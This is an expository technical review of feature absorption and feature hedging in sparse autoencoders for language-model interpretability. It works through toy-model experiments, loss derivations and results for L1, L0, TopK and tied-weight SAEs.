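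On this account, absorption makes the latents mutually exclusive, so Dorrell regards it as a form of feature splitting. Ordinary splitting replaces an "animal" latent with latents for "dog", "cat" and "bird". Absorption does the same but keeps one latent for the animals that have no latent of their own.

A dictionary can meet Dorrell's condition and still not be optimal. The analysis also allows any non-negative activations and ignores the encoder, which in a real SAE has to compute them in a single step. Ignoring the encoder makes no difference in the two-feature case, because the encoder vectors in the proof by Chanin and colleagues produce the required activations exactly.

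Dorrell tested the prediction on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The SAE was trained on a collection of web pages, and on text from that collection, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among its 3,700 or so sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, to code, or to French and German Wikipedia, and they tended to be hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words fired very widely on French text, including whenever a latent for "as" or "like" fired.

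The result fits the theory, but the test is lenient because the condition depends on the range of activations, not on how often they occur. A single input on which the child's latent fires strongly without the parent's can be enough for a pair to pass. The violations on unfamiliar text show that pairs can fail, so the clean result on familiar text is still somewhat informative.

### How training might get there

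Training won't necessarily find a solution just because it has a lower loss. Neither the toy model post nor the proof shows how training arrives at absorption, but the terms of the loss suggest a way it could.

Suppose an SAE has already learned the true features. Because of shrinkage, its parent latent reconstructs slightly less than the full parent direction, say 0.9 of it. The child latent fires only when the parent feature is present, so adding a little of the parent direction to its decoder vector reduces the error on the inputs where it fires and adds none on others. The parent latent is then stronger than it needs to be when the child is present, and weakening it there lowers the L1 penalty. The SAE can do this by adding a negative component of the child direction to the parent latent's encoder vector. This brings back the reconstruction error, and the cycle repeats until the parent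 latent no longer fires when the child is present.

This reasoning implies that training would move an SAE away from the true features even if it found them. But real training starts from random vectors and may never come near the true features, so the toy experiment is better evidence that ordinary training ends in absorption, at least with four features.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption differently. They study the reconstruction loss without an L1 term, for features so rare that they almost always fire one at a time. For a fixed pattern of which latents fire on which features, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is held fixed, and vice versa. Training can still get stuck at what they call a partial minimum, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone does not lower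 the loss but changing both together would.

Their example is a "Dog" latent that should fire on four breeds. They prove that if some encoder can produce such a latent, then some encoder can also produce an absorbed version. In that version, "Border Collie" has its own latent and the "Dog" latent fires only on the other three breeds. They connect this pattern with a partial minimum where training can stop.

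Tang and colleagues use a slightly different hierarchy from the one in the toy model. Their parent feature is present exactly when one of its children is, so it never fires alone, and the latents respond to the directions of the individual breeds. Their theorem also shows only that the absorbed pattern is possible, not that training will produce it.

The larger disagreement is about whether absorption is a failure of optimisation. The partial minima that Tang and colleagues describe have a higher loss than the best solution, so a better training method could escape them. They recommend restarting latents that never fire and pulling some latents towards directions known in advance. In the four-feature model, however, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true features, so only a change to the loss, the architecture or the data could remove the incentive to absorb. Both mechanisms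 may operate in a large SAE, but for strict hierarchies under an L1 penalty, this incentive is enough to produce absorption.

### What changes with an L0 penalty

For 0 ≤ δ < 1, an input with both features activates two latents, so its L0 penalty stays the same. At δ = 1, the parent's latent is inactive for that input, leaving only one active latent. This lowers the expected number of active latents on the toy data from 0.30 to 0.25.

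Complete absorption therefore lowers both penalties. The L1 penalty falls gradually as the parent latent fires more weakly when the child is present, and the total reduction depends on the strengths of the features. The L0 penalty falls only once absorption is complete, by the same amount for strong and weak features.

In a JumpReLU SAE the drop can come earlier, because the threshold sets weak activations to zero. Suppose absorption has reached some δ below 1 and the threshold sets the parent's latent to zero on inputs with both features. This reduces the sparsity penalty by λ on each of these inputs and leaves a squared error of at most (1 − δ)². The loss is therefore lower once 1 − δ is smaller than √λ. With λ = 0.04, this happens once δ exceeds 0.8.

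The penalty is flat up to that point, so something else would have to bring the SAE that far. Yet the Gemma Scope SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them at every layer they could test. The lack of a smooth downhill path from the true features evidently does not prevent absorption. This may be because a latent for a specific word learns everything about that word, including its first letter, before a clean first-letter latent exists.

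### Absorption without any penalty

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity term, so the proof does not apply to them. Chanin and colleagues tested BatchTopK with a larger toy model, because an SAE with very few latents learns the wrong features if k is too large for its size. The new data had 12 perpendicular features of strength 1. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, and the child fired on 60% of those and no others. The other ten each fired independently on 15% of inputs.

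With k = 2, which allows an average of two active latents per input, the SAE again showed a clear absorption pattern in the latents for the parent and child features. One figure caption gives k = 12, but that limit would have no effect on data with only 12 features.

Counting the latents that each dictionary needs explains why. With one latent per true feature, the average number of active latents is

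0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14

This is above the limit of two. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, only one of the two latents fires on any input with the parent, and the average drops to

0.40 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.90

which is within the limit. The difference of 0.24 is p11, the share of inputs that contain both features.

An SAE with the true features has to leave out 0.14 activations per input on average. Each omitted activation has strength 1, so leaving it out adds a squared error of 1. Ignoring biases, this SAE therefore has an MSE of 0.14, while the absorbed dictionary reconstructs everything. Because absorption needs fewer activations, it lowers the reconstruction error, which is the only term left in the loss.

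The same calculation gives the advantage for other values of k:

| k | MSE with the true features | MSE with absorption | Advantage of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 3, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so their loss is the same. An L1 penalty, by contrast, favors absorption however many latents the SAE may use. But setting k higher than necessary doesn't favor the true features either, because many other dictionaries would also reconstruct the data perfectly.

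The experiment used a k slightly too small for the true features, so it shows that BatchTopK SAEs absorb in that case but not whether they also do so when k is large enough. This may matter little for language models, which probably have many more features active on a typical token than a k of 32 or 64 allows.

A plain TopK SAE applies its limit to each input separately. With k = 2, absorption helps on every input that contains the parent, the child and at least one other feature, because it frees a slot for that other feature. About 80% of inputs with both parent and child contain another feature, which gives absorption an advantage of 0.19, somewhat more than under BatchTopK. Chanin and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and found absorption in them.

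### Is the real hierarchy strict?

All of these arguments assume that a child feature never fires without its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions whether this describes absorption in language models. If the absorbing latent stood for a child concept, it should lie inside the parent's latent. None of the absorbing latents in the analysis did, and for 99.99% of them, neither latent contained the other. The paper concludes that absorption occurs when two separate concepts overlap and the SAE uses the more specific one for the tokens they share.

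The toy model would predict part of this result even for a perfect hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, the child *feature* is present only when the parent feature is, but after absorption the two *latents* never fire on the same input. Comparing the latents by the inputs on which they fire would therefore also make them look incomparable. This makes the finding weaker evidence against strict hierarchies than it first appears.

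The paper also reports that each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the parent's latent missed, so a parent in a real SAE loses its tokens to many latents, which a toy model with four features cannot show. Not every missed token is absorbed. Among Indonesian verbs that a probe classified correctly but the parent's latent missed, only 1 of 84 with the prefix ber- and 6 of 243 with the prefix meN- were cases of absorption. The paper attributes the other misses to the language model, which encodes the first letter of these verbs only weakly. In the toy model every feature fires at full strength, so weak encoding cannot explain why a parent latent fails to fire.

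If absorbing latents in language models stand for concepts that sometimes occur without the parent, p01 is above zero and reconstruction along the path is no longer error-free. Each time the child fires alone, its latent adds part of the absent parent to the reconstruction, so the training loss trades this error off against the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

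## What happens when parent and child do not fire in step

In the toy model of absorption, the parent always had strength 1 and the child never fired without it. Real features are probably less regular. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* relaxes these assumptions one at a time, with the same four perpendicular features and an L1 penalty. The SAE still absorbs the parent in both cases, but often only partly.

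### When the parent's strength varies

The first variation keeps the hierarchy strict but draws the parent's strength at random around 1, with a spread of 0.1. The post calls this spread a standard deviation. In the appendix of their paper, Chanin and colleagues call it a variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.32. They report these activations:

| Input | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
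|---|---|---|
| Parent at 1.00, no child | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent at 1.00, child at 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent at 0.90, child at 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent at 0.75, child at 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The post's own run gave almost the same values, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, for the parent's latent when the child is also active. This is partial absorption, because the parent's latent still fires, though at about a fifth of its normal strength. It stops firing once the parent is weak enough.

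A latent that has absorbed the parent outputs the parent and child directions in a fixed proportion. If the parent drops to 0.90 while the child stays at 1.00, its closest fit is 0.95 of each. Chanin and colleagues describe the weak firing of the parent's latent as a correction for this. Because an activation can't be negative, the parent's latent can add some of the parent direction but can't remove any.

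The whole table follows from the path in the absorption proof with δ = 0.78. The child's latent adds the full child feature and 0.78 of the parent, a vector of length √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. The parent's latent adds the rest of the parent, which is 0.22 when the parent fires at 1.00 and 0.12 when it fires at 0.90. At 0.75 the latent would have to subtract 0.03, so it does not fire, and the output contains 0.03 too much of the parent.

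When both features have strength 1, the two activations add up to 1.49. The sum would be 2.00 with separate latents and 1.41 with full absorption, so partial absorption achieves most of the possible reduction in the L1 penalty.

Neither the post nor the paper calculates why δ settles near 0.78, but we can make a rough estimate if we assume the strengths follow a normal distribution. Raising δ lowers the penalty on inputs where the parent is stronger than δ and adds error where the parent is weaker. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent falls below 0.78 on only 1.4% of the inputs that contain both features, and the two effects balance when λ is about 0.003. With a variance of 0.1, the parent would fall below 0.78 on 24% of these inputs, and λ would have to be around 0.6 for the effects to balance. Shrinkage would then reduce a lone parent's activation to about 0.7, but the table lists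 it as 1.00. The post's "standard deviation" is therefore almost certainly right.

The same estimate predicts that absorption weakens as the spread grows. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same λ, δ falls to about 0.3, and the parent's latent fires at about 0.7 when the child is active. Roughly, the child's latent absorbs the part of the parent's activation that is almost always present when the child fires.

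A correction is needed only when the ratio of the two strengths varies. If parent and child grow and shrink in proportion, the absorbing latent can follow them by scaling its activation. How much this ratio varies in language models is an open question. According to the post, it probably differs slightly between contexts, but the post includes no measurements. For the larger benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose average strengths between 4 and 5 and standard deviations that average about 0.5. This spread, again roughly a tenth of the average strength, is also a design choice.

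Only full absorption reduces an L0 penalty, by λ on each input with both features. It also introduces an average squared error equal to half the variance of the parent's strength. If that strength has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.005, so full absorption gives a lower loss than the true features when λ is above 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.3, λ has to exceed 0.045.

### Measuring partial absorption

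The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues used on Gemma Scope counts a word only if no main latent fires on it. By that rule, only the last row of the table counts as absorption, although the child's latent supplies most of the parent direction in all three rows with a child.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, instead measures how much of the probe direction the absorbing latents write, as a share of what the absorbing and main latents write together. For the three rows with a child, the shares are 0.78, 0.87 and 1. The benchmark averages this share over all test words that the probe classifies correctly, counting words without absorption as zero. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues report an "absorption fraction" from this benchmark for the same purpose, to detect parent latents that still fire but more weakly.

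Chanin and colleagues prefer the stricter rule for judging whether a latent still works as a classifier, since a latent that fires weakly has still detected its feature. This reasoning holds only if the user counts every activation above zero as a detection. Someone who ignores activations below 0.25, for instance to remove noise, would miss the parent in all three rows.

### When the child sometimes fires alone

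The other variation sets all strengths back to 1 and loosens the hierarchy, so that the child fires with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The post compares two SAEs, one with an L1 coefficient of 0.005 and the other with 0.02. Both coefficients are far above the 0.00003 that the post lists for its basic set-up, and it doesn't explain the difference.

| Input | Parent's latent (L1 0.005) | Child's latent (L1 0.005) | Parent's latent (L1 0.02) | Child's latent (L1 0.02) |
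|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child alone | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the smaller coefficient, the parent's latent still fires whenever the parent is present, but at 0.61 instead of 1 when the child is also present. Absorption is complete with the larger coefficient. The single run reported in the paper resembles the smaller-coefficient result, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 when the child is present.

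The child's latent contains only part of the parent direction because any parent direction it adds to the reconstruction is an error when the child fires alone. The 0.61 is not a correction for a changing ratio, since the parent's strength is constant here.

In the fully absorbed case, geometry implies that the child's latent should fire at √2, or 1.41, when both features are present, as in the strict hierarchy. When the child is present alone, its projection onto the same decoder vector is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the latent reconstructs half of the child and adds half of the absent parent, leaving a squared error of 0.5. The measured activations, 1.40 and 0.70, are each about 0.01 lower, which is the shrinkage that an L1 coefficient of 0.02 should cause.

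The weaker absorption fits the same pattern with δ = 0.39. The child's latent should activate at √(1 + 0.39²) = 1.07 when parent and child fire together and at 1/1.07 = 0.93 when the child fires alone, which matches the table. The error when the child fires alone is only 0.13.

With the larger coefficient, the encoder vector of the child's latent also contained some of the parent, which had not happened in the strict hierarchy. The post doesn't explain this, but the activations may. The latent has to fire at 0.70 when the child is alone and at 1.40 when the parent is also present, so the parent must add 0.70 to its score. But the latent must not fire when the parent is alone, so its bias must be −0.70 or lower. In a strict hierarchy with constant strengths, the child never fires alone, so the latent can fire at 1.41 whenever the child is present, without the parent component or the negative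 bias.

### How often the child must fire alone

Neither source works out how many lone firings it takes to make absorption a bad bargain. An L0 penalty gives the simplest answer. These are the losses of the true dictionary and the fully absorbed one on each kind of input:

| Input | Probability | True features | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | p10 | λ | λ |
| Both | p11 | 2λ | λ |
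| Child alone | p01 | λ | λ + 1/2 |

Absorption saves λ each time the features fire together and costs 1/2 each time the child fires alone. It therefore has the lower loss when p11 × λ is greater than p01 × 1/2, that is, when

λ > p01 / (2 · p11)

This holds for λ below 1/2. Above that value, the loss is lower if the absorbing latent does not fire when the child fires alone, because firing adds λ to the loss and removes only half of the squared error of 1.

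If the parent is active in 95% of the child's firings, the two fire together 19 times for every time the child fires alone. Over those 20 firings, absorption subtracts 19λ from the loss and adds 1/2, so it lowers the loss once λ exceeds about 0.026. The table applies the formula to other relations, including the positively correlated pair from *Feature Hedging*, with p11 = 0.05 and p01 = 0.075.

| Relation | p01 / p11 | λ needed for full absorption |
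|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 0 | any λ above 0 |
| Child fires alone 5% of the time | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Child fires alone 20% of the time | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Positive correlation | 1.5 | none below 1/2 |
| Independent features in the toy model | 3 | none below 1/2 |

In the independent run, the parent fired on a quarter of inputs, so the child fired without it three times as often as with it. The formula gives 1.5, far outside the range where it applies. In general, a λ below 1/2 can favour full absorption only if the child fires with the parent more often than without it, which positive correlation alone does not guarantee.

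Absorption can occur even when parent and child fire independently, if the parent is very common. When a parent fires on 80% of all inputs, it also fires on 80% of the inputs where an independent child fires, and the threshold for absorption is only 12.5%.

The first-letter task is close to the worst case by this measure. The word "short" always starts with S, so p01 is zero and the threshold disappears. Absorption rates measured on spelling may overstate how much an SAE absorbs when the relation between two concepts has exceptions.

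When the parent's strength varies and lone firings also occur, the two errors add under an L0 penalty. Full absorption then has a lower loss than the true features if λ exceeds σ²/2 + p01/(2 · p11), where σ is the standard deviation of the parent's strength. With 5% lone firings, increasing σ from 0 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.026 to 0.031.

The formula compares only two dictionaries. Tilting the child's latent slightly away from the parent gives a better compromise between inputs where both features fire and inputs where only one does, but in the 95/5 case this barely changes the threshold.

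The λ in these thresholds and the L1 coefficients in the experiment are on different scales. Under an L1 penalty, full absorption saves only 0.59λ on an input with both features, instead of λ. The SAE with a coefficient of 0.02 absorbed the parent completely, which doesn't contradict a threshold of 0.026.

Under an L1 penalty, absorption can also increase gradually with λ. For small δ, absorption reduces the penalty by about λδ on each input with both features and adds an error of about δ² on each input with only the child. The best δ is therefore about λ · p11/(2 · p01), so slight absorption lowers the loss at any λ. For the independent features, this is λ/6, which is too small to notice at the coefficients in these experiments.

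The estimate matches the direction of the effect in the experiment but not its size. For 5% lone firings and λ = 0.005, the estimated δ is about 0.05, while the trained SAE had a δ of 0.39. Neither description fully specifies what the 5% is a share of, and rarer lone firings would narrow the gap. Training may also not have reached the lowest loss.

In a strict hierarchy, the true features fail Dorrell's condition for a locally optimal dictionary. They pass if the child fires even once without its parent, and that firing can be weak as long as it exceeds the child's average activation over all inputs, which is about 0.05 here.

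A pair can pass and still show absorption. The true features in the 95/5 data pass at any L1 coefficient, but in the SAE trained with a coefficient of 0.02, the parent's latent still did not fire whenever the child was present.

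## Tied weights and dictionaries of the wrong size, late 2024

When a parent feature is absorbed, its latent's decoder still represents the parent, but its encoder must make the latent fire only when the parent appears without the child. The encoder and decoder vectors therefore have to differ. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tried to prevent absorption by tying the SAE, which forces the two vectors of each latent to be the same.

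### Why tying removes absorption

Suppose a tied SAE without biases has the absorbed dictionary, with one latent pointing along parent and the other along parent + child, both of length 1. On an input with only the parent, the parent's latent fires at 1. The other latent also fires, at 0.71, because its direction overlaps with the parent. The output is 1.5 · parent + 0.5 · child, which gives a squared error of 0.5. On an input with both features, the output is 2 · parent + child, which gives a squared error of 1. An untied SAE avoids both errors by adjusting its encoder. A tied SAE can stop two latents from interfering only by making their directions perpendicular.

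On the four-feature data, the tied SAE learned the true features. It also learned the ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero. A tied latent picks up about a tenth of each overlapping feature, and tilting its encoder vector away from them would also tilt its decoder vector.

Perpendicular latents need not be the true features. A tied SAE could instead have one latent along parent + child and one along parent − child. These also reconstruct both kinds of input exactly, with activations that add up to 1.41 for each. With the true features, the activations add up to 1 when the parent is alone and 2 when the child is present. If the child is present in a fraction q of the parent's firings, this sum averages 1 + q, so the rotated pair has the lower L1 penalty once q exceeds 0.41. In the toy data q was 0.2. Even above 0.41, training might stay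 at the true features, because a small rotation away from them raises the penalty before a larger one lowers it.

### The case for untied weights

Readers of the post pointed out that researchers had stopped tying SAE weights for a reason. Uhlig quoted the explanation that Bricken and colleagues gave in 2023. In their SAEs, latents with similar decoder vectors, such as the three base64 latents, had encoder vectors that were further apart, which kept one latent from firing on another's inputs. Bricken and colleagues also argued that an encoder with its own weights comes closer to the results of slower sparse coding methods.

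Uhlig also cited Neel Nanda, who had replicated the work and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Nanda argued that the encoder needs the direction that best detects a feature amid interference, while the decoder needs the feature's own direction. Another reader, Pearce, added that untied encoders give sparser activations because they remove activity that other latents can account for better.

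Chanin replied that absorption also makes activations sparser and causes the encoder and decoder to differ, so neither observation shows that an untied SAE has found better features. A language model may have features that are active very often, such as "noun" or "is alphanumeric", and an SAE that represents them faithfully will be less sparse. He asked for a firing pattern on which an untied SAE finds the right features and a tied one does not. Nobody in the discussion gave a specific example, though one reader warned that toy models may be too symmetric to show the benefits of untied weights.

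Later measurements leave the dispute open. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values are well below these in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Full absorption of one child would give 0.71 for both the parent's and the child's latent, and full absorption of three children would give 0.5 for the parent's. Similarities in this range could therefore come from absorption, the avoidance of interference, or both.

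In *Broken Latents*, Chanin and Till (2024) trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found latents that seemed to mix features. They don't report how often this happened, so it isn't clear whether tying helped somewhat or not at all. The toy models had always had exactly as many latents as features, so Chanin and Till went back to artificial data and changed the SAE's width. They called any latent that doesn't match exactly one feature a "broken latent", whether or not the failure fits the definition of absorption.

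### More latents than features

The wide case had four perpendicular features and eight latents. Each feature fired independently on 20% of inputs, always at strength 1. An ideal SAE would use four latents and leave the other four inactive.

The untied SAE had a latent for each feature, but it left only two of the spare latents inactive. Of the others, one duplicated an existing latent and one represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, only the combined latent fired, so the total activation was about 1.41 instead of 2.

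The three latents can reconstruct the input without error. The latent for feature 0 can have the encoder vector feature 0 − feature 1, and the latent for feature 1 can have the reverse, so neither fires when both features are present. The combined latent needs a negative bias so that it fires only then.

Chanin and colleagues listed a hierarchy as a requirement for absorption in their 2025 comparison of absorption and hedging. The four features here had no hierarchy and were uncorrelated. Features 0 and 1 fired together on 4% of inputs, as chance predicts. Merging them in an SAE with four latents would cause the same error that kept independent features separate in the earlier toy model. A spare latent prevents this error because both features keep their own latents for inputs on which they appear separately. The requirement therefore holds for a dictionary without spare latents, but when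 there are spare latents, an L1 penalty rewards merging any two features that sometimes fire together.

Whether this result counts as absorption depends partly on the definition, since neither feature's own latent has taken over the other. The effect on someone using the latents is much the same, because the latent for feature 0 misses a fifth of that feature's occurrences and its decoder vector gives no sign of this.

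Training evidently does not find every combination that would lower the loss. Features 2 and 3 coincided just as often as features 0 and 1, and two latents were still unused, so the SAE could have lowered the loss by the same amount again by combining features 2 and 3.

A tied SAE on the same data learned the four features and left the other four latents inactive. A tied latent for the combination would fire at 0.71 whenever one of its features appeared alone, so it would increase error on far more inputs than it would reduce it. The tied SAE still found the true features when Chanin and Till made features 1 and 2 children of feature 0.

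Tying thus passed every test in which the dictionary was wide enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) still ties its SAEs, partly to prevent absorption, even though this may worsen reconstruction. However, language-model SAEs probably have too few latents.

### Fewer latents than features

For the narrow case, Chanin and Till used 20 perpendicular features, numbered 0 to 19, and an SAE with five latents. From feature 0 to feature 19, the strength fell steadily from 20 to 1 and the firing probability rose steadily to 0.3.

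An SAE that ignores a feature of strength m makes a squared error of m² whenever the feature fires. If the feature fires with probability p, the average squared error is p × m², so five latents should go to the five features with the largest p × m². The table gives this value for some of the features, assuming the probability rises in equal steps from 0.015. This assumption reproduces the ranking in the post.

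| Feature | Probability p | Strength m | p × m² | p × (1 − p) × m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 17 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 16 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 15 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 14 | 20.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 13 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 12 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 11 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 0.195 | 8 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

Features 4 to 8 rank highest, and when all 20 features fired independently, tied and untied SAEs both learned exactly these five. Having too few latents did not by itself cause the SAEs to mix features.

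Chanin and Till then made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent. In the tied SAE, the latents for features 5 and 7 each contained some of feature 12 and a small negative amount of the other child.

The negative parts have a plausible purpose. When both children are present, both latents write some of feature 12, and together they would write too much of it. The negative parts reduce this excess. They also keep the two latents perpendicular. Suppose the directions are

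- latent for feature 5: feature 5 + 0.4 · feature 12 − 0.08 · feature 7
- latent for feature 7: feature 7 + 0.4 · feature 12 − 0.08 · feature 5

The shared parent contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the inner product of two latents, and the negative parts contribute −0.08 each, so the total is zero. The trained latents were indeed perpendicular to one another. This also rules out the penalty on overlapping decoder vectors that Till had proposed earlier that year, since there is no overlap to penalize here.

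The result was worse when the parent was important enough to warrant a latent. With feature 6 as the parent of features 5 and 7, the tied SAE used only two latents for mixtures of the three features and the remaining one for feature 3, even though feature 9 was next by p × m². The bias may explain this. An SAE's bias can always supply a feature's average, p × m, which lowers the error of ignoring the feature to p × (1 − p) × m², shown in the last column of the table. Feature 3 ranks above feature 9 by that measure because feature 9 fires more often, so the bias removes a larger share of its error.

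### Several peaks in one latent

In the SAE with feature 12 as the parent, Chanin and Till plotted how strongly each latent fired over a sample of inputs. The plots showed a single peak for each of the three clean latents and four peaks for each of the two mixed latents.

The invented directions above show where four peaks come from. Up to a constant scale, the latent for feature 7 would fire at 3.2 when only feature 12 is present and at 2.0 when features 5 and 12 are present. It would fire at 16.2 when features 7 and 12 are present and at 15.0 when all three are. The wide gap separates inputs with feature 7 from inputs without it, and the narrow gaps come from the negative part of feature 5.

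Unlike the true features, these activations are visible in any SAE, so Chanin and Till built a training method on them. It works as follows:

1. Train the tied SAE normally on 50 million samples.
2. Keep a running estimate of each latent's largest activation over the last 50 batches, and set a threshold at 0.7 times that value.
3. On every input where a latent fires below its threshold, add a penalty equal to the squared cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the input (after subtracting the bias).
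4. Phase in the threshold and the penalty over another 50 million samples, then continue to 150 million in total.

In the example, the threshold would be about 11.3. Inputs with feature 12 but not feature 7 fall below it, and the penalty pushes the latent's direction away from feature 12. Without feature 12 in the latent, the negative part of feature 5 no longer helps either.

With this penalty the SAE recovered features 4 to 8 exactly. When feature 6 was the parent, the SAE learned clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 but no latent for feature 6, although omitting feature 6 raises the loss more than omitting any other feature. Chanin and Till suspect that the penalty kept the latent for feature 3 from moving to feature 6. The outcome was the same in 19 dimensions, where the features overlap slightly. Someone searching this dictionary for the parent would find nothing, though that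 is less misleading than finding a latent that mixes the parent with its children.

The method has not worked well on language models. Chanin and Till suggest that the peaks may overlap there, or that a single latent may mix too many features for the peaks to separate. They also doubt that the strongest peak always belongs to the feature a latent should represent.

Peaks can have other causes. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had studied latents in language-model SAEs that fire together more often than chance predicts. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, Clarke described a case where one latent responds to a day such as "Monday" and another to a space at the start of the token. When both fire, each is roughly half as strong as the day latent is when it fires alone. Chanin replied that the days of the week may lie on a circle in activation space, which would also produce several peaks, and that a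 model might use weak activations to represent uncertainty, which would blur the peaks. A peak would then be part of the concept, and a penalty that removed it would do damage.

### A single latent

All the narrow SAEs so far had to represent children as well as parents. An SAE with room for only the parent might avoid the problem. Nabeshima (2024) had relied on this idea in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, writing that smaller SAEs learn abstract latents while larger ones capture details. A Matryoshka SAE contains a narrow dictionary that must reconstruct the input on its own. If that dictionary learns a clean parent, wider ones can add the children without absorbing it. Nabeshima reported that the design completely avoided absorption in a toy model.

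But a plot of the learned directions showed slight mixing between parent and child features, and Chanin asked whether this came from choosing dictionary sizes at random during training. Nabeshima tried including every possible size in every batch, and the mixing remained.

Chanin and Till tested the idea in its simplest form, with one latent and four features of strength 1. The parent fired on 30% of inputs. Each of its two children fired on 40% of the inputs where the parent fired, and on no others. The fourth feature fired independently on 20% of inputs.

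The latent consisted mostly of the parent, with some of both children and none of the independent feature. Its encoder and decoder vectors were nearly identical even though the SAE was untied, and a tied SAE learned almost the same latent. Unlike in absorption, both vectors contained a positive amount of each child, so tying the weights had no mismatch to remove.

When features form a hierarchy and an SAE has too few latents, mixing the children into the parent's latent lowers the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues had found a related problem in a language model trained for extreme sparsity, where neurons still responded to several features because this improved next-token prediction. They expected SAEs to avoid the problem because SAEs train on MSE, but that expectation fails in this case.

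Nabeshima questioned whether the mixture was a mistake. If a parent has two children and usually appears with one of them, most of the parent's inputs point partly in the children's directions. A latent that means "one of these clusters is active" might reasonably point between the clusters. Chanin and Till wanted one latent per true feature. The single latent fails by that standard, even though it may still detect the parent on every input, because using its decoder vector to add "animal" to a model's activations would also add some "dog".

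The size of the effect in language models remained unknown. Chanin and Till expected less mixing if a parent fires alone much more often than with any one child, and they stressed that their toy experiments were not proofs. In May 2025, Chanin and colleagues named the effect "feature hedging" and calculated the loss that causes it.

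## Why narrow dictionaries hedge: reconstruction error, May 2025

Chanin and Till's single latent had four features to represent, three of them in a hierarchy. In the May 2025 paper, Chanin and colleagues reduced the problem to two features, f1 and f2, and an SAE with one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent f1 and ignore f2.

The features were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each had strength 1, and f1 fired on a quarter of inputs. The experiments differed only in how often f2 fired with f1 and without it.

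### One latent for two features

| Relation | f2 fires when f1 is present | f2 fires when f1 is absent | Amount of f2 in the latent | Effect of a higher L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 20% | 20% | none | nothing to remove |
| Strict hierarchy | 20% | never | positive | none |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | positive | can remove it |
| Anti-correlation | 10% | 20% | negative | none |

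In the hierarchy, f1 is the parent and f2 is the child. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

For the positively correlated pair, an L1 penalty coefficient of 0.001 left some f2 in the latent, while a coefficient of 0.1 left none. A strong penalty did not help with the hierarchical or the anti-correlated pair. Chanin and colleagues first described these experiments in a forum post, and added the exception for the positively correlated pair to it in April 2025.

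When the two features were independent, the latent was clean, but the SAE's bias pointed along f2. Its length was 0.2, exactly the rate at which f2 fired, even though the data had no constant offset. The bias acts like a latent that is always on, so it forms a hierarchy with every feature, with the bias as the parent.

Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE a second latent for the two correlated pairs, with the L1 coefficient at 0.001, and it learned both features exactly. Correlation therefore causes mixing only when one of the features has no latent. A second latent would not solve the problem for the hierarchical pair, because the SAE would then absorb the parent.

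### How much of f2 the latent contains

The paper does not derive these amounts, but they follow from least squares. Suppose the latent fires with the same activation whenever f1 is present and never otherwise. The SAE then has only two possible outputs, its bias when f1 is absent and the bias plus the decoder vector when f1 is present.

For any group of inputs, the single output with the lowest mean squared error is their average. The inputs without f1 average P(f2 | not f1) · f2, where P(f2 | not f1) is the probability that f2 fires when f1 is absent. The inputs with f1 average f1 + P(f2 | f1) · f2. The first average is the best bias, and the difference between the two is the best decoder vector:

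bias = P(f2 | not f1) · f2

decoder = f1 + [P(f2 | f1) − P(f2 | not f1)] · f2

The bracketed term is zero for independent features, positive for hierarchical or positively correlated features, and negative for anti-correlated features. In the anti-correlated case, the bias adds 0.2 of f2 to every output, but f2 fires on only 10% of the inputs where f1 is present, so the latent subtracts 0.1 of f2 on those inputs.

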